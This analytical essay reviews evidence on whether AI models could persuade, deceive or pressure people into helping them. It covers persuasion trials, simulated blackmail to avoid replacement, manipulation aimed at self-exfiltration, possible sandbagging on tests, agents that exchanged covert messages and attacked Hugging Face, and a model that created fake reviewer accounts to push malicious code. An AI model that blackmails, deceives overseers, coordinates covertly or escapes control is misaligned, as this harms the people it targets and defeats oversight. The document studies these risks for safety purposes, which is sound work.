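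We would expect this pattern if people are better at noticing that an approach has failed. The trade publication SC Media reported a similar case, in which an agent worked for an hour without finding a weakness that a human analyst exploited in about five minutes. But the developers in the contest knew their agent well, knew which challenges it had failed, and gave it further attempts. Tang and colleagues do not report how many of the five challenges the agent would have solved with the same extra attempts but no guidance.

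*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of working in a 2025 student competition. The 17 teams that directed a chatbot by hand solved an average of 2.7 of the 16 challenges, the two teams whose agents worked alone solved 5.5, and the three teams that combined an agent with human guidance solved 7.7. The last two groups were small, and teams chose their own method, so the most skilled students may have chosen the combination. The combination's advantage was clearest in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code), but agents did better alone on web challenges.

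*Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues, also studies reverse engineering. The researchers had 24 novices and 24 experts each analyse one program with AI and another without it. They marked each person's written explanation out of eight and divided the mark by the minutes taken. By this measure, AI roughly doubled the novices' rate of understanding, bringing it up to the experts' level. The experts did not improve significantly, and the models sometimes misled them about where a program's weaknesses were.

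The study compared pairs only with people working alone, and used models from 2024 such as GPT-4o, so it cannot show what the experts would add to a current agent. In a smaller result that bears on this question, models were right 85% of the time and people 66% when naming parts of a program that used a well-known, documented algorithm. On the other parts, models scored 57% and people 65%, which was not a significant difference. Only 13 parts used a well-known algorithm, but if models do best on documented material, they are likely to lack an insider's knowledge of how a particular office works, most of which nobody has written down.

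AI may also make experts faster even when it does not help them solve many more problems. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports on a 36-challenge contest the company ran in November 2025. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The top AI teams worked three to four times faster than their human rivals, but the strongest human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the strongest AI team solved 32. Hack The Box says people oversaw the AI teams' agents, so the figures do not include a model working alone. Teams also chose whether to use AI, and the company sells security training, so it has a commercial interest in finding that human skill still matters.

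The largest body of evidence that expertise helps comes from ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or higher skill. Most of the difference was between novices and intermediate users. Novices were also much more likely to give up with nothing written when a session ran into trouble.

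A model rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. The figures also don't show how the model would have done alone. But Anthropic's definition of expertise suits the study of insiders. An accountant who has never written a program counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a program must enforce and notice when it breaks one. Among sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs succeeded 29% of the time and people in software jobs 34%. Knowing the work, as employees do, seems to matter more than knowing how to program.

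All the security contests in which a person improved on an agent used models from 2025. In the RAND retest, which used models from April 2026, a human partner had almost nothing to add. A person's technical skill is therefore probably becoming less valuable in purely digital tasks. Knowledge of a particular organisation may stay valuable for longer, at least until the organisation gives the model access to the same files and meetings.

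### What a person contributes besides skill

The 2024 review included only experiments that reported scores for the person alone and the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that this excludes tasks that one or both cannot do without the other. Many plans that a mixed team might attempt are tasks of this kind. For example, the scheduling model described earlier could not keep a server plugged in without a person's help, however well it reasoned.

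Suppose a fraud takes two steps, preparing convincing paperwork and then getting a payment approved. A clerk has a 20% chance of managing the paperwork and a 90% chance of getting the approval. A model has an 80% chance with the paperwork but no way to get a payment approved. If the two steps are independent, the clerk would have an 18% chance of completing the fraud alone and a 72% chance with the model preparing the paperwork.

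| | Paperwork | Approval | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Model alone | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Each does the step it is better at | 80% | 90% | 72% |

On each step, the pair does only as well as its better member, so a study of either step alone would find no synergy. On the whole plan, the pair succeeds four times as often as the clerk alone, and the model alone never succeeds. If the clerk meddles with the paperwork and lowers its chance of passing from 80% to 60%, the plan still works 54% of the time, three times the clerk's own rate. The pair can therefore do worse than its better member on the digital step, as pairs did in most of the studies, and still do much better on the whole plan than either member would alone.

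The gain depends on the zero in the table. If the firm lets its assistant approve payments, and the assistant has the same 90% chance as the clerk, the assistant succeeds alone 72% of the time. Involving the clerk then doesn't help the plan, and it adds the risk that the clerk will confess. Whether a misbehaving model needs an accomplice therefore depends partly on what the organisation lets its AI systems do unaided.

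Access is the easiest of these contributions to see. In a small example from the William & Mary contest, the person gave the agent a file it could not fetch. Standing is harder to measure. People may grant a request from a colleague of ten years without question, but telephone to check if the same request comes from an AI assistant. Physical action includes carrying a device out of a building or being in the room when an engineer wants to switch something off. The studies in security and biology measured none of these contributions. Contestants had permission to attack their targets, everyone worked at a computer, and no participant had a reputation with the people on the other side.

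When the model comes up with the plan, it also has to find an accomplice, which lowers the chance of success. If the model in the table has a one in ten chance of getting the clerk's help, the whole plan succeeds about 7% of the time, compared with 72% when the clerk's help is certain and 0% when the model acts alone.

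## Experiments on whether models can win over or pressure people

The model's one in ten chance of getting the clerk's help was only an illustration, and experiments can provide better estimates for some kinds of help. A model that needs a person's help can try to persuade, pay, deceive or threaten them. Researchers have tested persuasion on tens of thousands of people and deception on far fewer. The main tests of threats used simulations with fictional victims.

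### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. In most of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person trying to win them over, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

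| Persuader | Rise in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. AI's advantage over them seems to come from how much information it can deliver, because it did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds. Participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones, and whether they felt a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that persuader's claims that were wrong. An overseer who relies on an AI system's summary may be just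 as poor at spotting false claims in it.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

AI can also change what people do, at least when the act is easy. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

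*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. People who talked with an AI model for about seven minutes were more likely than those in the control group to sign a real petition with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

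In all these trials, the researchers told the AI to persuade, but in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had it only give advice. Participants talked to ChatGPT, another participant or nobody, then chose how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. They rated the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and chance could explain these differences.

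ChatGPT affirmed people's existing plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An assistant this agreeable might encourage an employee who already had a bad idea, but it probably wouldn't recruit a reluctant one.

### Developers' manipulation tests

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model for manipulation, which it defines as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative methods.

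The experiments measured how often the model attempted manipulation separately from whether people changed their minds. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained something manipulative when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. The instruction did not significantly increase how many people changed their minds, so counting manipulative replies is a poor way to estimate a model's influence.

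Each topic had two behavioural measures, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. Only two of the six measures differed significantly between the groups. People who had talked to the model were more willing to sign a policy petition and to stake part of their bonus on an investment. The model had no significant effect on health behaviour. India's results also differed from those of the other two countries.

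*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a model that was more manipulative than others on one task was not necessarily so on another, and that the highest rates of manipulation occurred only when instructions openly permitted it. A good score on investment advice may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would treat the engineer who can switch it off.

### Deception, trust and reliance

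A person can become an unwitting accomplice simply by trusting whoever is asking. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a week-long experiment modelled on romance scams. Each of 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a human and an AI system, without knowing that either partner was an AI. The AI had instructions to conceal this. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% of volunteers (roughly ten people) did so for the AI, compared with 18% (roughly four) for the human. The volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI.

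As in the case of the technician who left a server plugged in, the request looked ordinary and its real purpose was hidden. But the sample was very small, ten other volunteers had dropped out, and the two partners recommended different apps for different reasons. The human partners also had only six hours of training. Still, the experiment suggests that an AI system can build enough trust in a week for some people to do it a small favour.

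The researchers also interviewed people who had worked inside scam operations. All 34 of those interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using AI daily. But the operations still left the final request for a large sum to experienced people, because they did not trust AI with the step where a mistake would lose them the most money.

Emotional reliance might give a chatbot more influence over its user. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that a measure of withdrawal rose in one group of users and a measure of lost control over time spent with AI rose in another, each by about 18%. These are changes within each group over time, so something other than the chatbot may have caused them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined conversations with companion chatbots and found emotional dependence alongside harm to the relationship 25 times.

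*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has a stronger design. It randomly assigned people to three weeks with the chatbot Replika or to an activity without AI, but it was designed to test whether the chatbot helped or harmed their social lives. Such studies make it plausible that some users would find a chatbot's request hard to refuse, but they do not measure whether those users would break a rule for the chatbot.

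### Payment

None of these experiments offered people money to break a rule. Such a trial would be hard to make realistic, because volunteers would not risk their careers by taking a bribe the experimenter had approved. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few ambitious employees of an AI company might compromise its security for an extreme reward.

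The fraud records are better evidence that money wins people over, since nearly a third of the accomplices in the 2026 survey of fraud examiners were suppliers. But a model would need funds, or a promise that someone believed, and a payment leaves a record. A model could more easily pay for an errand that looks legitimate, because the person running it needn't know that anything is wrong.

### Threats in a simulated office

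The best-known evidence on threats is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In the main version, the model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, none of the models misbehaved.

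The researchers deliberately made blackmail look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that nobody senior was available to overrule him, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic said models preferred ethical options when they had them. The rates therefore measure what models did when they seemed to have no other option, not how often they would threaten someone in ordinary use.

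The simulation also couldn't show whether threats work, because the executive was fictional and no real person had to choose between giving in and calling security. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside tests. In August 2026 CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reported that models had invented identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

### How newer models behave

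Newer Claude models do much better on the original test, and Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score (heise, *Anthropic finds answer*). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the earlier models' blackmail mainly to training that taught good behavior mostly through chat conversations, which did not prepare the models for situations where they could act on their own.

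A model may get a perfect score partly because it was trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the original one, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. When they trained an older model on examples of an AI resisting temptation, its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to 15%. Adding good reasons for resisting to the examples cut it to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice produced the same improvement with far less data, which suggests that the effects of training extended to new situations.

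Some evidence also suggests that models behave better because they recognise a test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

Lynch and colleagues also built new simulations, one of which comes very close to a model recruiting an insider. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. The model raised the problem with managers, who told it to drop it, and later found that it could not send messages outside the company. It then gave a hesitant junior employee the evidence, explained what a human could do that it could not, and helped her write a post for researchers at other companies. She published the post, although the model had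 warned her that she might lose her job and said it would not ask her to take that risk.

The employee provided access the model lacked, but another AI system played her part, so the simulation does not show that a real employee would have agreed. She had also contacted the assistant several times unprompted, and in the story its concern was justified. The researchers had no reliable way to count this kind of coaching and counted only cases where the model itself sent confidential information outside the company. This happened in nine of 260 runs across 13 models. Each model had 20 runs, so even a model with no such cases could have a true rate as high as about 16%.

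In another simulation, a company founder asked the model to help hide a payment he had made to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 did so in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 warned the investors without the founder's permission, so a dishonest user cannot be sure that an AI accomplice will keep the secret. The results are not a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers searched for situations that produced failures and refined them against particular models.

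### What a developer would have to prove

Dassanayake and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a misaligned model inside an AI company would probably try to manipulate staff. They reason that almost any hidden goal is easier to pursue without restrictions, and employees have the authority to remove them. People are often the weakest part of an organisation's security, and many employees would talk to the model every day. They also cite tests in which models deceived their developers, including a version of the blackmail scenario in which Claude Opus 4 made threats 84% of the time.

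Newer models pass the blackmail test, which weakens that evidence, but better training does not remove the other reasons a model might turn to manipulation. The argument also applies only to models with a harmful goal, and it includes no estimate of how many models have one.

Dassanayake and colleagues think such attempts would probably succeed without special defences. An AI company's staff work under intense competitive pressure and often have to take highly technical claims on trust. Existing defences mostly screen for harmful computer code, whereas manipulation can look just like helpful advice. Employees might then, knowingly or not, help a model copy itself out of the company and escape its control. The researchers argue that an escaped model could cause a catastrophe, such as through biological weapons or cyberwarfare.

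They want developers to address this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a system will not create an unacceptable risk. The main claim might be that the chance of a model copying itself out of the company is at most one in a million per year. To support it, the developer would have to show that the model will not succeed through a cyberattack and, separately, that it will not succeed by manipulating staff. There are three ways to support the claim about manipulation:

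- **Inability:** the model could not manipulate staff successfully even if it tried. The developer could show this directly, through tests with people, or indirectly, by showing that the model lacks a necessary skill such as long-term planning or understanding what others believe.
- **Control:** the company's safeguards would stop an attempt before it did serious harm.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model would not make the attempt.

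For a direct inability argument, the paper suggests being 99% confident that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each test. Even if the model never succeeded, a developer would need about 4,600 attempts per test to reach that confidence (0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰ is about 1%). With a new participant for each attempt, one test would need nearly half as many people as all nine of Google DeepMind's studies combined. A success rate just below 0.1% would also be nearly 1,000 times higher than one in a million, so even if the model made only one attempt a year, other barriers would have to provide most of the safety.

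The paper judged in 2025 that current models probably couldn't carry out advanced manipulation attacks, so developers could rely on that inability. The later persuasion trials make this harder, because a developer can no longer argue that its model is less persuasive than a skilled person. The developer might still show that the model cannot plan a long campaign or does not know enough about the company. A model might deliberately do badly on tests of these abilities, so the developer also has to show that the model was really trying.

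Dassanayake and colleagues consider current evidence for trustworthiness largely insufficient, and Sonnet 4.5's behaviour when it was less aware of being tested supports this view. In 2025 they noted that nobody had tested whether a model could manipulate people into helping it escape oversight. The 2026 simulation with the junior employee tested whether a model would try, but not whether a real person would give in.

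### From changing a mind to breaking a rule

Signing a petition takes very little effort, and participants in the Save the Children experiment risked at most £1. An employee who breaks a serious rule might lose their career, and most offenders in the 2026 fraud survey lost their jobs. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their petition experiments measured behaviour that required fairly little of participants, and that the results may not apply when more is at stake.

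Changes in opinion were also a poor guide to action within those experiments. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between opinion change and petition signing was 0.05, although with so few combinations the true figure could be as high as about 0.5. Of eight approaches to persuasion, the one that changed opinions most raised signing least, by 16.2 points, while the one that raised signing most did so by 23.7. A developer that measures only opinions could therefore either overstate or understate the danger.

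The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but they increased action mainly among people who already did. At work, a model might likewise have more success with an employee who already resents the company, or thinks a rule is pointless, than with a loyal one. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and others (2024) in which advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether the advice came from a person or an AI system. That experiment is a better guide to rule-breaking than a petition is, but its participants were not risking their careers.

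How long the effect of persuasion needs to last depends on the plan. A conspiracy that takes months would need an accomplice who stays committed, and the effects of a single conversation mostly fade. But opening a door or approving a payment takes only a minute, and an AI assistant in an office can talk to the same employee every day.

A model may also need help from only one person out of many. Suppose a conversation raises petition signing from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. The same effect on an act that one employee in 10,000 would otherwise commit would raise the rate to only 2.3 in 10,000. But across 1,000 employees, the chance that at least one would commit the act would rise from about 10% to 21%. The effect may be much smaller when people could lose their jobs, and no trial has measured it under those conditions.

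The earlier recruitment calculation implies that if a model openly asked 1,000 people to break a rule, someone would almost certainly report it. Its messages would also be in the company's logs. The risk is greater if the model can already tell which employees are unhappy, or if its request looks so routine that nobody thinks to report it.

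## Reported incidents involving both a person and an AI system

Real incidents can show how people behave when their careers are at stake, which the experiments on persuasion could not. Several have come to light since 2025, mostly through court papers and AI developers' disclosures. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others. In the United States, a criminal complaint sets out an investigator's sworn reasons for a charge, and an indictment means a grand jury found enough evidence for a trial. Only a guilty plea or verdict establishes that the defendant committed the crime. A civil complaint is one party's account of a dispute.

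| Incident | The person's part | The AI system's part | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording device at OpenAI | An engineer allegedly planted it | Allegedly answered questions about meeting rooms and building a recorder | Unproven criminal charge |
| Deleted US government databases | Two dismissed employees attacked their former employer | Allegedly answered technical questions | Guilty plea and jury verdict for the attack |
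| Dorsia lawsuit | An engineer allegedly took secrets to a rival | Allegedly helped plan his move and warned him against taking them | Civil allegation |
| Mexican government breach | An outside hacker stole data | Helped with the break-in | A security firm's findings |
| UK AI Security Institute test | A software maintainer refused malicious code | Submitted the code and pressed for its approval | The institute's own investigation |
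| Attempts to help or "free" a chatbot | Users acted on what it told them | Encouraged or allegedly directed them | One man's account and a civil allegation |

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in a meeting room that the company's executives use. Nine days later, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had been an engineer there since July 2025. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has fired him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). His defence has asked the public to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), and he is presumed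 innocent unless proven guilty in court.

Alfozan could enter the building but had no right to use the room, which only executives and their assistants could book. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes two AI systems that allegedly helped him. About six weeks before the main events, he reportedly asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent about the size of the company's meeting rooms and where outside partners usually met. Then, between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife for help building a recorder. Prosecutors have not charged her. The FBI connects the account to Alfozan partly because it contained references to his own chatbot account and shared technical identifiers with it. It is unclear which company made the chatbot.

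If the allegations are true, the staff agent's role is the more interesting one for an employer. Without the agent, an engineer who wanted to know where the important meetings took place would have had to ask colleagues, and an executive's assistant might have wondered why he was asking, whereas the agent could answer without making anyone suspicious. Its answers would have been proper for almost any other employee, since people look for meeting rooms every day, and building a recorder is an ordinary hobby project. On the published allegations, both systems were tools, because neither had any evident information that the user meant to bug his employer.

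The case began when someone found a recorder in an office room. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, but the room had no camera when the recorder was put there. The company then installed one, and its footage from 5 October showed him looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag that held his wallet, his identity card and a second recorder. The chatbot records could help explain what he was doing, but prosecutors would have had a case without them. When Gioino's article appeared, OpenAI had not answered a question about whether Alfozan's prompts had alerted it beforehand.

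Investigators do not know whether the device ever recorded a conversation, because OpenAI copied its memory card but could not read any of the files. Nobody has proved whom any recordings were for, either. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). A court ordered Alfozan to stay in custody after prosecutors cited his resources and his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Those arguments mainly concern whether he might flee. The charge concerns the interception of conversations, and prosecutors can prove it without showing that he worked for anyone else.

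### The deleted government databases

The best-supported case involves Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers who worked for a contractor in Washington that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015 and received prison sentences. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the company learned of Sohaib's conviction only after giving him access, and it dismissed both men in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

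Prosecutors reconstructed the next hour almost minute by minute in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026). All the times are approximate.

| Time | What happened, according to the indictment |
|---|---|
| 4:50 pm | The company dismisses the brothers and disables Sohaib's account |
| 4:55 pm | Sohaib tries to connect and fails, but Muneeb gets in and tells him so |
| 4:56 pm | Muneeb begins to delete databases |
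| 4:59 pm | Muneeb asks an AI tool about hiding traces of the deletions |
| 5:44 pm | Muneeb asks the tool a similar question |
| 5:52 pm | About 96 databases are gone |

The deleted material included sensitive investigative files and records of Freedom of Information Act requests. That evening Muneeb also allegedly copied about 1,805 files belonging to the agency that handles workplace discrimination complaints.

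The brothers wanted revenge and had an account that still worked. The AI tool's contribution is harder to judge. Prosecutors say the brothers turned to it when they did not know the commands they needed. But the deletions began three minutes before the first question recorded in the indictment, so Muneeb evidently knew how to start. The indictment does not include the tool's replies, so there is no way to tell whether the tool refused, whether its replies were correct or whether he followed them. The company's mistake of closing only one brother's account at the moment of dismissal probably mattered more than the tool.

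Sohaib, rather than the AI tool, was the accomplice. On 1 February, more than two weeks before the dismissals, he looked up a stranger's password in a government database at his brother's request, and someone then used it to read that person's email. Asking a colleague to join a plot is usually risky, but these two were twins with similar criminal records. In law, a conspiracy is an agreement between people, and the grand jury charged the two brothers with conspiracy. The indictment describes the AI tool as something they used.

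Courts have now settled most of the facts about the attack. Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, which lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of password trafficking, illegal possession of a firearm and conspiracy to commit computer fraud.

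The use of AI is less settled. Prosecutors mentioned it in the Justice Department's arrest announcement, *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, and in the January 2026 indictment, but not when they announced the verdict. The jury could convict Sohaib without deciding anything about the questions his brother had typed, so the verdict was not a finding that AI helped to destroy the databases.

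### Employees who left for a competitor

Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, has accused a former senior engineer of taking its secrets to a rival start-up called Rumor. According to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, Dorsia alleges that he planned his departure with a Claude account the company was paying for, and ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him. These are a former employer's claims in a New York state court, and the case may look different once the engineer has answered them.

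Of these cases, the alleged warning comes closest to a model objecting as a colleague might. The engineer had legitimate access to the information and the assistant. Planning a move to another company is normally lawful, so Claude could help with that and still advise against taking anything along. If the account is accurate, the model had enough information to see the danger and argued against the harmful part of the plan, so it did not share the engineer's aim.

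But the warning went only to the person who already knew about the plan. An organisation learns of a suspected fraud when an employee tells a manager, but if an assistant warns only the suspect, nobody else finds out unless they read the conversation. A plotter might even benefit by learning from a good warning where the legal risks are.

The AI system had a much simpler alleged role in a Colorado case, transcribing conversations. Law360's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes* reports an advisory firm's claim that an employee used an unapproved AI note-taking app to record confidential client meetings before she left for a competitor. A voice recorder and a typist could have produced the same records, though more slowly and at greater risk of someone asking questions. Dorsia was paying for the account at issue in its case and could presumably look at it, but an employer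 has no such access to an app it never approved.

### An outsider in Mexico

All these people began with some access that an employer had given them. In February 2026 the security firm Gambit reported that an unidentified hacker without such access had used Claude to break into several Mexican government agencies and steal a large amount of data. Claude objected at first but later complied.

Like the Akhters, the hacker chose the aim, and the model again did what a user asked. The hacker needed more from the model, because finding a way in took technical work that it could do, while Muneeb Akhter only had to log on. A capable model may therefore replace a skilled criminal partner for an outsider, whereas an insider may need it only for a few missing facts.

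Defences against outsiders and insiders also differ. A government targeted by an outside hacker has to rely on keeping the intruder out and on the AI company's safeguards, because it can't dismiss someone it has never employed, close an account it never issued or hope that a colleague will notice something odd. An employer has all those options against an insider, but the insider may need so little help from an AI system that safeguards on the model make no difference.

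### The maintainer who refused

In the cases described so far, a person had the harmful plan. In July 2026, a model tried to get a stranger to help with a harmful plan of its own. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing several models on a hacking challenge, with live internet access and the usual cyber safeguards disabled. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, had no connection to the test.

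The model could submit a change, but someone else had to approve it, as with a payment that needs two approvals. According to The Record, the model looked up the developers' public profiles, created several accounts and used some of them to endorse its own work. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. GitHub, which hosted the project, disabled the fake accounts.

Mythos 5 made three accounts it controlled look like independent reviewers. Agreement among three real reviewers who work separately is good evidence that a change is safe, but accounts controlled by one model will always agree, so their endorsements are no evidence of safety. Counting endorsements would have misled the maintainer, who looked at the code instead.

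The institute ran the challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten runs (about 8%). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The 8% rate is an average across several models, so Mythos 5's own rate could have been far higher if it did only a minority of the runs.

Nobody had asked the model to attack the project. According to tbreak, the institute said it had never before seen a model deceive a real person so seriously without prompting. Anthropic replied that the conditions did not represent its production models, and OpenAI said they did not reflect ordinary use. Both points are fair, since members of the public cannot normally switch off the safeguards, but they are less reassuring about staff at a company or testing body who can.

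*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a follow-up the institute published in October, examined whether the model might have thought the target was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. The relevant knowledge was therefore available to the model, which is enough to say that it acted knowingly under Shah and colleagues' broad definition. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. As with their perfect scores in the simulated blackmail tests, it is unclear whether they would behave the same way outside a test.

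Having been misled is a better excuse in four other incidents that Anthropic has reported. In each, the people running a security test told Claude in good faith that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude was like a technician who leaves a server plugged in because someone misinformed him about what he was doing.

### Incidents without a human accomplice

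The maintainer was targeted but declined to cooperate. In many of the loss-of-control incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, the AI systems did not even try to recruit a person. The best-documented example in Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* is the attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents had started to misbehave on OpenAI's own servers about two months before the attack. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and later used it to share passwords and report their progress. OpenAI's staff first noticed a problem when the agents crashed a server, but they overlooked the messages. The agents broke in again within days of the repairs.

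These agents' accomplices were other AI agents. A person recruited as an accomplice might report the plan, but agents from the same developer that face the same obstacle may cooperate much more readily. A model may therefore have little reason to recruit a person while it can get what it needs from other agents. It would need a person mainly for an approval or a physical act.

Models have also given people false information that benefited no evident accomplice. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*. Had detectives acted on it, they would have used police powers on the basis of something a model invented. Four organisations cite the tip in a lawsuit against several leading AI companies, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive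 Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They list it with the Hugging Face attack and several other events in which they say a model acted "without human intervention". That description fits most of the incidents on their list, so the list provides little evidence about cooperation between people and AI systems.

### People who acted for a chatbot

A few people have acted in the physical world because a chatbot seemed to want them to. In September 2025, CNN reported that a man in New York State, whom it called James, had come to believe that ChatGPT was conscious and had set out to free it from its "prison". He spent a little under $1,000 on computer equipment and followed ChatGPT's instructions for building it a new home in his basement. He told his wife that he was making something like Amazon's Alexa. ChatGPT approved of this cover story, telling him that the lie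 "buys us time".

James had no access to ChatGPT's weights, so nothing he built could have contained the model, and he defeated none of OpenAI's checks. The incident resembles a conspiracy between a person and a model to get the model out of its developer's control, with a lie to hide the plan, but no other sign emerged that ChatGPT had a plan of its own. A simpler explanation is that it was agreeing with him, as it did with most people's plans in the experiment by Maier and colleagues. James later concluded that he had been suffering from a delusion, after reading about another man's similar experience.

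In *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit filed in March 2026, a father alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, convinced his adult son that it was conscious and in love with him. He says it sent his son to a place near Miami's airport to intercept a truck supposedly carrying a humanoid robot. No truck came, and the son later took his own life. Google responded that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. The court has not yet decided the case. If the father's account is accurate, the son went at a chatbot's direction to intercept a shipment that did not exist, and anyone he met there could have been at risk.

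Other requests were milder. In June 2025 Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* reported that people had been writing to the newspaper's technology journalists because ChatGPT had told them to expose their supposed discoveries. Two months later, when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users who were attached to it protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. These users protested publicly and did not evade oversight, but they extended the use of a model that its developer had meant to retire, without needing any prompting from a model.

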